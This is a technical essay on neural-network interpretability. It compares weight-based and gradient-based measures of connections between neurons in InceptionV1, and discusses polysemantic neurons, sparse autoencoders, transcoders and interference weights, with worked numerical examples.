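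Conductance uses the straight line between the images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that this is equivalent to integrating the gradient along a curved path through the hidden layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that a neuron's activation can rise and then fall along such a path. An actual image produces every point on the curve, while a straight line between activations may pass through combinations that no image can produce. But those images are darkened photographs, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Leino and colleagues raise this concern. Their measure can avoid the problem by averaging over ordinary photographs, but then the shares no longer add up.

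Defenders of the straight line argue that it follows from reasonable principles. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that it is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers four other sets of axioms that integrated gradients alone satisfies within a class of methods. These results fix the mathematical problem, but someone who prefers another route can still reject one of the axioms.

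Liu and colleagues defend the baseline differently. They say that a contribution explains a change from a baseline, so contributions measured from different baselines don't have to agree. They expect agreement only among baselines that all represent an absence of signal. On the quiet MNIST neuron, they compared a black baseline with grey, white and the average digit. The strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80%, and on most images nearly all of them kept their signs. On a few images, almost every path changed sign. There the neuron's activation lay between its activations on the two baselines, so it rose from one and fell from the other, as $u$ does in the example.

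In the retina model, the rankings of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.96 between two baselines, the average frame of the movie and a plain grey screen. The ratio of total contributions to their sum varied more, from 6.2 with the average frame to 8.2 with grey. In these two networks, the choice of featureless baseline therefore has little effect on which connections to draw and somewhat more on how strong they appear. Both networks are much smaller than InceptionV1, where a detector for darkness or missing colour could be far more sensitive to the choice.

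## Where weights and gradients disagree

The expanded weight between two neurons is the product of the weights along each path between them, summed over all paths. It is the same for every image, whereas fixed-input gradients and shares of a neuron's activation vary from image to image. The two approaches can therefore give different connection strengths for the same pair of neurons, and sometimes one shows a strong connection where the other shows none.

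### Agreement in a linear network

The disagreement comes entirely from the nonlinear steps. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write several measures as versions of one formula for the effect of neuron $i$ on neuron $k$:

$$\sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } k}\ \prod_{\text{steps}} w\,g(z)$$

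The measures differ only in $g$, the factor for each nonlinear step. For the gradient, $g$ is the slope of the nonlinearity, which for a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. For DeepLIFT, it is the change in a neuron's output between a baseline and the image, divided by the change in its sum. For expanded weights, $g$ is always 1. In a linear network, each neuron's output equals its sum, so $g$ is 1 for every measure and they all agree.

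Some measures also multiply this strength by the earlier neuron's activation. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, whatever the amounts. If the person puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 500, so the first contributes more even though the second has the stronger connection. Gradient times activation, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and ablation all give these two contributions. Liu and colleagues report that, in a linear network, the contribution of a single path likewise equals the effect of removing it.

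The same relationship holds in models of real brains. Connectome Interpreter's *Saliency* documents a software tool for studying the wiring of the fruit fly's brain. The tool computes a "signed effective connectivity" between neurons, which is the fly's counterpart of expanded weights. In a purely linear model, this equals the gradient. The two differ more as more neurons saturate or fall below their thresholds, because the gradient then depends on which neurons are active. They remain similar if a model with nonlinear steps stays mostly within its linear range. In an image network, the difference likewise depends on how many gates between the two neurons change state from one photograph to another.

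### One small network measured five ways

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to make all the measures disagree:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\qquad z=h_1+h_2$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of fine pattern to the left and right of a point. Then $h_1$ fires when the left side has clearly more pattern, $h_2$ fires when the right side does, and $z$ fires in either case, so $z$ detects a boundary whichever side is patterned.

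The path from $a$ through $h_1$ has weight 1 and the path through $h_2$ has weight −1, so the expanded weight from $a$ to $z$ is 0. The expanded weight from $b$ to $z$ is also 0. The gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is (1, −1) at the input (3, 1), where only the gate of $h_1$ is open, and (−1, 1) at (1, 3), where only the gate of $h_2$ is open. At (0, 0) both gates are closed, so the gradient is (0, 0).

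At (3, 1) the target's value is 1, and the measures give the following results:

| Measure | $a$ | $b$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded weights | 0 | 0 | How would $z$ respond to this input if both gates were open? |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | How would $z$ respond to a slight change in this input? |
| Gradient times activation | 3 | −1 | How much would this input add if the present gradient held all the way from zero? |
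| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | How much of the rise in $z$ is due to this input if both inputs grow together? |
| Ablation (drop in $z$) | 1 | −1 | How much would $z$ fall if this input alone were zero? |

Each of the last three values for $a$ is its activation, 3, times the fraction of a line on which the gate of $h_1$ is open. Gradient times activation uses only the end of the line, where the gate is open, so the fraction is 1. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the gate opens halfway, so the fraction is a half. Ablation moves $a$ from 0 to 3 while $b$ stays at 1, and the gate opens when $a$ reaches 2, so the fraction is a third.

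Only the integrated gradients sum to the target's value. Gradient times activation sums to 2 because it leaves out the bias of −1 in $h_1$. The two ablation effects sum to 0, although setting both inputs to zero at once lowers $z$ from 1 to 0. Ancona and colleagues found that the number of inputs removed together also matters for photographs. When they covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes, the results focused on the main subject only for the larger squares.

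The zero from the expanded weights is correct for a network with both gates open, but no input opens both gates in this network. The gate of $h_1$ opens only when $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than 1, and the gate of $h_2$ opens only when $b$ exceeds $a$ by more than 1.

Gradients can hide the connection too. They show no effect at (0, 0), or when averaged over (3, 1) and (1, 3). Averaging gradient times activation over those two inputs gives 1 for both $a$ and $b$, because each is larger when it excites the target. A reader could conclude from that average that more pattern on either side always excites the target, when it can also suppress it.

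### The boundary detector in InceptionV1

The same cancellation occurs in mixed3b:345, a vertical boundary detector in InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen high-low frequency detectors in the layer below, mixed3a. Those that respond to a change across a vertical line strongly excite the boundary detector, whichever side has the high-frequency pattern.

One layer further back, conv2d2:89 has some of the strongest weights to the high-low frequency detectors. It excites each detector from one side and inhibits it from the other, and the sides are reversed for detectors that face opposite ways. In a simplified one-dimensional example, the weights are [1, 0, −1] for one detector and [−1, 0, 1] for its mirror image. If the boundary detector adds both with equal weight, the expanded weights are [0, 0, 0]. *Visualizing Weights* shows that the actual expanded weights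 from conv2d2:89 to mixed3b:345 cancel in this way, although conv2d2:89 strongly influences the detectors in between.

This is unlikely to be an isolated case. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons with the largest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries, and later neurons often respond the same way whichever side is patterned. The early edge neurons that respond regardless of which side is dark have the same structure. Cancellation is likely wherever a neuron responds the same way to patterns that the layer below distinguishes, because it then receives input from neurons whose own weights are opposites. Image classifiers need many such neurons because they have to recognize a cat whether it is darker or lighter than the sofa.

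*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that removing the nonlinear steps is not a great approximation, but argues that the result gives a reasonable idea of how the middle neurons would have affected later ones if they had fired. This argument is fair for one middle neuron at a time, but less convincing for a sum over neurons that rarely fire together at the same place, such as a high-low frequency detector and its mirror image.

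### Limits that hold for every image

The article also mentions that its researchers treated positive and negative influences separately. One way to do this for expanded weights is to add up the positive paths and the negative paths without combining the totals. Let $P$ be the sum of all positive path products between two neurons at given positions, and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. The expanded weight is $P-N$. If ReLUs are the only nonlinear steps, the gradient on any image is the sum of whichever paths are open, so

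$$-N\ \le\ \text{gradient}\ \le\ P$$

In the small network, $P$ and $N$ are both 1 for each input, and the gradient reaches both limits. A diagram with these two numbers would show a strong connection of mixed sign, while the expanded weights show no connection.

If $N$ is zero, the gradient can't be negative on any image, and if $P$ is zero, it can't be positive. Either way, the expanded weight never has the wrong sign, although its magnitude may be too large. The main paths from colour detectors to the black-and-white detector mixed3b:208 all inhibit it, so $P$ is small compared with $N$ for these connections. We can therefore use the weights alone to identify some connections for which expansion is safe.

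Calculating the limits does not require listing the paths. For two layers, write $W^+$ for the positive entries of a weight array and $W^-$ for the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

$$P=W_2^+W_1^++W_2^-W_1^-,\qquad N=W_2^+W_1^-+W_2^-W_1^+$$

However, these limits may be far wider than the range the gradient covers on real images. Two neurons in InceptionV1 usually have many paths of both signs between them, so the positive and negative totals can both be large even if the open paths always roughly cancel. Checking whether the gradient ever comes near its limits requires running the network on images.

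### Three remedies

*Visualizing Weights* proposes three ways to find connections that cancel, but leaves them for a future article. One is to find the largest possible gradient between two neurons. For $a$ and $z$ it is 1, at inputs such as (3, 1). Finding the inhibition also requires the smallest gradient, which here is −1.

The best case is hard to compute for a deep ReLU network. Researchers usually optimize an image by following a derivative, but the gradient between two neurons stays constant until a gate flips, so its own derivative is zero almost everywhere. Softening the gates could help, as could searching a large set of photographs for the most extreme gradients. An optimized image would have the same weakness as a feature visualization, since it may be unlike any photograph. Nobody seems to have published such a search for pairs of hidden neurons in an image network.

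Another common remedy is to use the gradient on a particular example. On a photograph with a textured animal to the left of a plain wall, the gradient would show that a fine pattern on the left excites the boundary detector. Only another photograph, with the animal on the right, would reveal the opposite case. One example can therefore prove that a connection exists, but not that its sign is always the same.

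The remaining remedy is to factor the gradients from many examples into a few major cases, and several groups have done something close to this. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) stack the gradients between two neighbouring layers for every data point into one large matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of it. They don't subtract the average first. Doing so would delete any connection that is the same on every image.

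For the small network, the stack contains (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), and the decomposition returns a single direction, (1, −1). This direction correctly shows that the target depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$, but it merges the two cases, so a reader has to check the sign of the component on each input to see that the effect reverses.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a fully connected (not convolutional) network that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The features it found had fewer strong interactions than those found by principal component analysis, a standard method that factors activations instead of gradients. They aimed to replace neurons with new directions, not to explain the connection between two given neurons. The method did not substantially improve results on two language models.

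The connections between features can be drawn using the root mean square of the gradient over the data, because positive and negative effects could cancel in a plain sum. For the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), the root mean square of the gradient is 1 for both $a$ and $b$, while the average is 0. The root mean square measures the strength of a connection but not its sign, so a diagram needs both the root mean square and the average.

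Clustering keeps the cases separate. *PURE* (2024) takes the images that most activate a neuron, calculates how much each lower-level neuron contributed on each image, and groups images with similar contributions. For one neuron, this separated images of hairy dogs from images of mazes. For mixed3b:345, the same method might separate boundaries with texture on the left from those with texture on the right, though *PURE* uses contributions rather than gradients.

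The closest match in a convolutional network is Liu and colleagues' model of the mouse retina. They applied principal component analysis to the contributions of the model's 256 channel-level paths during a movie. For one output cell, four components accounted for 88% of the variation, and each combined excitation and inhibition into a different receptive field. This suggests that a few cases can describe a target whose connections keep changing, at least in a network this small.

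### How often cancellation misleads

The best argument for using the weights is that cancellation is a reason to include the intermediate layers. A diagram that keeps mixed3a between conv2d2:89 and the boundary detector shows both groups of high-low frequency detectors, with opposite grids leading into them and positive weights leading out. Nothing cancels, and the diagram is the same for every photograph. However, the diagram is larger, and in InceptionV1 even the step from conv2d2 to mixed3a crosses a bottleneck that researchers usually skip.

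Some connections also appear to be nearly constant. Liu and colleagues' quiet neuron in the digit network affects the ten output scores in roughly the same pattern on every digit, scaled by how active the neuron is. The main exception is the cancellation on images of a 3 that they set out to explain. In the retina model, some paths changed sign during the movie, while others always excited or always inhibited.

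A defender of gradients can answer that the larger diagram still doesn't show which route is active for a given photograph. Any single number for the effect of $a$ on a target like $z$ is wrong for some inputs, and adding the middle layer still leaves the reader to work out which middle neurons are active. I find this convincing for explaining one photograph, but less so for describing the network as a whole, where the reader needs to see both routes.

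Published measurements don't yet show how common the problem is. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) comes close by counting signs. It connects concepts, which are clusters of similar image segments, across layers of networks such as ResNet-50, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. The strength of a connection is the share of the later concept's segments for which the gradient indicates a positive effect from the earlier concept. A share near 1 means consistent excitation, but a share of one half is ambiguous, because input $a$ would score one half over (3, 1) and (1, 3), and so would an input with tiny effects of random sign.

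Kowal and colleagues found weaker connections in early layers than in later ones when they averaged four-layer graphs over 50 classes, which would fit more mixed signs in the early layers. But when they included every layer of VGG16, the average strength fell in the later layers, so the trend depends on which layers they compare.

Melander and colleagues conjecture why early channels might have effects of mixed sign on class scores. Edges and textures in neighbouring parts of a photograph are strongly correlated, and a channel may have to contribute both positively and negatively to remove that correlation, as some cells in the retina do. They did not test this idea on connections between hidden neurons.

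Liu and colleagues surveyed the digit network and found that among neurons with the same small net effect, some had only weak paths, while others had strong paths that cancelled out. A small net effect therefore can't distinguish the two cases. However, they didn't compare expanded weights with gradients, and the network was not convolutional.

A direct test would compare expanded weights with gradients for every pair of neurons in two layers, such as conv2d2 and mixed3b. For each pair, researchers would compute the expanded weights and the gradient of the later neuron's sum on a few thousand photographs, then record the gradient's average, its root mean square and how often it is positive. Expanded weights are misleading when a pair ranks low by expanded weight but high by root mean square, or when the expanded weight has the opposite sign from most of the gradients. As a check, the test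 should flag the pair conv2d2:89 and mixed3b:345.

The test would also need a comparison with shuffled weights, because some cancellation happens by chance. A hundred paths of equal size and random sign typically have the net effect of about ten. One backward pass gives the gradients from a later neuron to all 192 channels of conv2d2, so a thousand photographs would take a thousand passes per later neuron, which is practical for a network as small as InceptionV1. Repeating the test for layers farther apart would show how many layers a diagram can skip before its expanded weights become unreliable.

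## Whether single neurons are the right things to connect

However we measure a connection between two neurons, it means little until we know what each one detects, and this is hard to determine for some neurons. In InceptionV1, neuron 4e:55 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out the possibility that it detects a subtle property shared by all three, because the images optimized to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns.

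A connection to a polysemantic neuron like 4e:55 has no single meaning. An earlier neuron that excites 4e:55 may help it detect cats or cars, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

### More features than neurons

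Olah and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the image, such as the presence of a car, and the layer represents it as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations across neurons. A layer of $n$ neurons has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The network can therefore represent extra features, though they interfere somewhat with one another, which matters little if they rarely occur together. This would explain why the car detector 4c:447 feeds neurons that mainly detect dogs.

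Two neurons, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are enough to represent three features:

| Feature present | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Car neuron, $\text{ReLU}(d_1+d_2-1)$ | Left-dog neuron, $\text{ReLU}(d_1-d_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The later neurons work correctly as long as only one feature is present. If dogs facing left and right appear in the same place, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1, and the car neuron fires even though there is no car.

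The weight from $d_1$ to the car neuron is 1, so a diagram that labels $d_1$ as a detector of left-facing dogs shows those dogs exciting a car detector. To connect features instead, we multiply each feature's direction by the weights. This gives 2 for the car feature, whose direction is (1, 1), and 1 for each dog feature.

### Reasons to stay with neurons

Each neuron has one gate, while a feature spread over fifty neurons passes through fifty gates. Neurons are also already part of the network, whereas any other set of units requires a second model, which has its own errors and depends on how it was trained.

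Many neurons in early InceptionV1 are also interpretable, and so are the weights between them. A curve detector in mixed3b gets most of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer below. The grid of weights from a simpler detector at the same angle has positive values in the shape of the curve, so the neuron responds to a matching piece of curve at each point along it. Detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it along the same line, and the pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next. Olah and colleagues set weights by hand according to this account and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. That would be hard to explain if neurons were the wrong units for curve detection.

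The best recent evidence for using single neurons comes from language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a small set of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top-ranked ones, and replaced each of the others with its average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, the usual alternative to neurons, were no smaller.

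Earlier comparisons favoured the autoencoders, partly because of where researchers measured the neurons. A transformer's MLP layer consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step between them. Earlier work used the layer's output, where no single coordinate has a special role. When Arora and colleagues used the activations at the nonlinear step instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. The channels of a convolutional layer also sit at a nonlinear step, which is some reason to expect the result to carry over. However, a small circuit can still be hard to understand, since 200 polysemantic neurons can preserve a behaviour without revealing how they produce it.

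### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

Another approach keeps single neurons as the units but separates the connections each one uses for different kinds of image. Suppose a neuron adds up four inputs, for whiskers, fur, headlights and bumpers. The inputs contribute (1, 1, 0, 0) on a photograph of a cat and (0, 0, 1, 1) on a photograph of a car. The average, (½, ½, ½, ½), describes neither photograph, but grouping photographs with similar contributions recovers both patterns.

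*PURE* applies this idea to the second-to-last layer of several ResNets. For each neuron, it uses gradient times activation to measure the contributions on the 100 most activating images, and sorts those images into two groups. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron" with its own inputs. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose average contributions are closest to the image's own. In one ResNet-50 neuron, this separated printed letters from orcas.

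To evaluate the groups, *PURE* cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Its method separated the crops better than clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer did, and almost as well as clustering the crops by appearance with DINOv2.

Activations do worse because they depend on everything in the photograph. One neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the photographs that activate it also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations without affecting this neuron. Contributions leave out most of these differences. This is good evidence that connections can be used to separate a neuron's meanings, though CLIP is an imperfect check. For example, another neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and parts of toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills,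 although the network may be detecting the same shape in both.

Clearly polysemantic neurons may also be a minority. When the researchers clustered each neuron's crops by appearance, splitting them into two groups made a large difference for only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons. That count is based only on the images that activate each neuron most strongly, so it could miss meanings that activate the neuron more weakly.

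More fundamentally, *PURE* separates a neuron's incoming connections but not its outgoing ones, because both virtual neurons keep the original's outgoing weights. It also can't reunite a feature that several neurons share. It could split $d_1$ into a dog neuron and a car neuron, but the car feature would still be half in $d_1$ and half in $d_2$.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find features that are spread over several neurons. It approximates a layer's activations at one position, $x$, as a sum of directions:

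$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, and $b$ is a constant. There are usually more features than neurons, but training limits how many are active at once.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps, or angles at which no neuron responds strongly. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on artificial curves at a range of angles. Some features matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

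The autoencoder also split polysemantic neurons. For example, mixed3b:359 responds to curves at two very different angles, and the autoencoder divided it into a detector for each angle and a third feature that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

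Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic survey. Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches of mixed3a and mixed3b, expecting most features to stay within one branch. That assumption turned out to be wrong. In a later experiment on the whole of mixed3b, even the feature most specialized to the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. A diagram for a feature that spans branches has to combine weight grids from each of them.

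### Connecting features in InceptionV1

Few researchers have connected such features in a convolutional network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), for instance, decomposes only the final stage of a ConvNeXt. The closest example is *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025), which traces a circuit through three layers. Bozoukov describes finding a connection by ablating the activations most closely related to a feature and locating the position in the next layer that changes most. The feature whose direction best matches the activations at that position becomes the other end of the connection.

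The circuit begins in mixed4b, with features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both lead to a feature for animals' faces in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Olah and colleagues had already found a similar structure among neurons, in which separate detectors for dogs' heads facing left and right feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

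The resemblance is encouraging, but Olah and colleagues also found that the left and right pathways inhibit each other. Bozoukov's procedure could miss this because it finds the largest effect without distinguishing excitation from inhibition. It also returns a feature even when the effect is weak. Bozoukov doesn't report testing whether the connections predict the network's behaviour.

A gradient would supply the missing signs and sizes. Suppose feature $s$ has direction $d_s$ in one layer, and the next layer's autoencoder detects feature $t$ with the weights $e_t$. If $W$ is the convolution between the layers and $M(x)$ records which gates image $x$ opens, the effect of $s$ on $t$, before $t$'s own threshold, is

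$$e_t^{\top}\,M(x)\,W\,d_s$$

Without $M(x)$, this is the equivalent of expanded weights for features. Including $M(x)$ gives a fixed-input gradient, which varies from image to image because the signal from $s$ passes through the gates of many neurons before reaching $t$.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders reduce this dependence on the image. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from those same activations, while a transcoder learns to predict the output of a nonlinear layer from its input:

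$$\text{output}\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces, but only a few of its features are active at once. Each feature has a single gate, so a signal doesn't have to pass through the separate gates of many neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders preserve more of a model's behaviour and give more interpretable features, though it includes no experiments on circuits.

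The recent work on connections between transcoder features concerns transformers, not convolutional networks. A transformer also contains attention, which moves information between positions, and normalization, which rescales it. To draw an attribution graph for one input, researchers freeze the attention pattern and the scaling factors at their values on that input. Everything between two features is then linear, and the connection from $s$ to $t$ is

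$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=d_s^{\top}J\,e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ detects, and $J$ is the frozen network between them. This is gradient times activation with features in place of neurons. If $s$ has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 1 to $t$'s sum. Since a transcoder only approximates its layer, the graph also needs "error nodes" for the part of the output that the features fail to predict.

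In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) drew such graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which answers questions about images. They found that features combining visual and semantic concepts appear only in the higher layers. To check their circuits, they changed feature activations and looked at the model's output, judging the results qualitatively. They ran these experiments in a version of Gemma whose MLP layers they had replaced with transcoders, so the results are better evidence about that version than about Gemma itself.

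In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a more direct test on FLUX.1, which generates an image from noise over several steps. They split each target feature's value before the ReLU into contributions that add up exactly to that value, apart from a constant that includes the biases. To test a graph, they scaled the activations of chosen features, using transcoders only in the layers containing those features and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Annotators then compared the images without knowing which the researchers had altered.

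In one experiment, the researchers tried to correct the generator's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Using features chosen from the graph worked more often than using the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than using features that were merely active at the same time. The connections therefore contained useful information beyond which features were active. But a typical graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes. Mazur and colleagues reduced it by summing each feature's contributions over all positions, which can hide positive and negative contributions that cancel out.

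Work on image recognition has not gone as far. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders that reproduced about 85% to 95% of the variation in the MLP outputs of CLIP's vision transformers. They scored the contributions of whole layers, not individual features. Zhou and colleagues describe a "transcoder" with a convolutional encoder, but it reconstructs its own input, so it is still a sparse autoencoder. A true convolutional transcoder would predict a layer's output from a window of the layer below, so each pair of features could have a grid of weights, as pairs of neurons do.

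### Transcoder features that resemble neurons

In language models, many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) searched 13 transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, such features made up 6% of all features in the smallest model and 37% in the largest, but accounted for 58% and 83% of feature activations, respectively.

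Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared a transcoder's gradient with that of the layer it replaced. This matters for connections because a transcoder with the wrong gradient gives the wrong effect for a small change in its input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was about 0.3. It was the same using the neuron-like features alone, but only about 0.05 using the other features. The other features were also less likely to reappear after retraining from a different random start. Two transcoders with a million features each had only about 22,000 in common, and nearly half of these were neuron-like.

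Transcoders did find some concepts that no single neuron represented cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in about 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. In another example, the model represented the colour red with three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features, but only at their strongest activations.

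These results may not apply to the early layers of InceptionV1. Many neurons in those layers can be interpreted without any decomposition, whereas neuron-like features were much less common in the early layers of the language models.

### Interference weights

Even when the features are right, some of the weights between them may be interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful. In the example with $d_1$ and $d_2$, the left-facing dog has a weight of 1 to the car neuron only because the dog and the car share $d_1$. When one dog is present, the bias of −1 keeps the car neuron off, so removing the weight would change nothing, but when two dogs face opposite ways in the same place, the weight helps cause a false detection.

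Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, kept track of the transcoder's errors, and multiplied the matrices along each path. This gave them about 331 million weights between tokens (words or pieces of words), positions, features and predictions. They measured each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changes the predictions, with

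$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $p$ contains the model's probabilities for the next token, $a$ contains the amounts that the weight adds to the tokens' scores, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If a weight adds 2 to the score of one token, its effectiveness is 0.5 when that token has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.002 when the probability is 0.001.

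Their other measure, helpfulness, is the average increase in the model's loss (its prediction error) when they ablate the weight. A negative value means the model predicts better without the weight.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to the prediction "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight is harmful whenever it affects a prediction. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token, which lead to plausible endings in capital letters. A poor choice of features can't have caused this interference, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

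The size of a weight was an unreliable guide to whether it was helpful. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to appropriate characters and punctuation, and those weights were helpful, but across the network large weights could be helpful, harmful or irrelevant. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, although helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate levels of effectiveness.

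Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still left tens of millions of weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that would still be more weights than the original model has parameters. They suspect that a readable model requires a better set of features rather than improved filtering of the weights.

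Nobody seems to have measured interference weights in a convolutional network this way. The same measures could apply to an image classifier, with class probabilities in place of next-token probabilities.

### Comparing neurons and features fairly

A direct comparison could use mixed3a and mixed3b in InceptionV1. Researchers would draw four diagrams with the same number of connections, using neurons, *PURE*'s virtual neurons, autoencoder features and convolutional transcoder features. They would then alter activations in mixed3a of the original network, on photographs they hadn't used to choose the connections, and measure how well each diagram predicts the result. Every diagram should predict the same thing, such as the activations of all the neurons in mixed3b. Otherwise, the autoencoder diagram could score well by predicting its own features while missing much of what the layer does.

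The test would have to count error nodes against the features. If error nodes account for 30% of a change, the features explain at most 70% of it, however clear their labels are. Researchers should also repeat the test with autoencoders and transcoders trained from different random starts, because a connection that appears in only one training run is more likely to come from that run than from InceptionV1.

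Readability needs a separate test, because the most accurate connections may not be the easiest to understand. People could study a diagram and predict how the target would respond to new images, such as a car without wheels. Tests of accuracy and readability might favour different units. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar difference in language models. When they kept only each layer's most active neurons and added a small learned correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, but the transcoders represented specific phrases better.

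## Choosing which connections to draw and testing them

In InceptionV1, the layer mixed3a has 256 channels and mixed3b has 480, so there are 122,880 weight grids between them, one for every pair of channels. A readable diagram has room for a few dozen. Whether researchers connect neurons or features, they leave out almost all the connections, and a reader needs some reason to believe that the ones shown matter more than the ones left out.

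### The largest weights and the long tail

Most weight diagrams show only the largest weights and omit the long tail of small ones. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues see polysemantic neurons as a sign that this tail could matter a great deal.

Suppose a neuron has ten inputs with weights of size 1 and 470 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and every input has an activation of 1. If the small weights all have the same sign, they contribute 47, while the large ones contribute at most 10. If the small weights have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 2. A list of the ten largest weights would be the same in both cases. The weights also don't show how strongly each input fires, so researchers have to run the network on images to find out which connections matter.

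### Scoring connections on images

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, combined weights and activations over many photographs to draw one graph of InceptionV1 for each ImageNet class. On each photograph, they measure the influence of channel $i$ on channel $j$ in the next layer as

$$L_{ij}=\max_{x,y}\,(a_i * W_{ij})(x,y)$$

where $a_i * W_{ij}$ is the activation map of channel $i$ convolved with the weight grid between the two channels. The result is the largest amount that channel $i$ adds to channel $j$'s sum anywhere in the photograph. Summit records the five most influential inputs to each channel, then counts how many photographs of the class put each connection on that list. It also counts how often each channel is among the most active in its layer.

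Summit chooses what to draw with personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A random walker follows the connections, is more likely to take those with high counts, and repeatedly jumps back to channels that the class often activates. The graph shows the channels the walker visits most. For the tench, a fish, these channels include a neuron for hands holding a fish, with inputs from neurons for scales, people and fish. People often photograph a tench just after catching it, which probably explains the hands. InceptionV1 classifies tench accurately, so nobody would have suspected the role of hands from its test scores.

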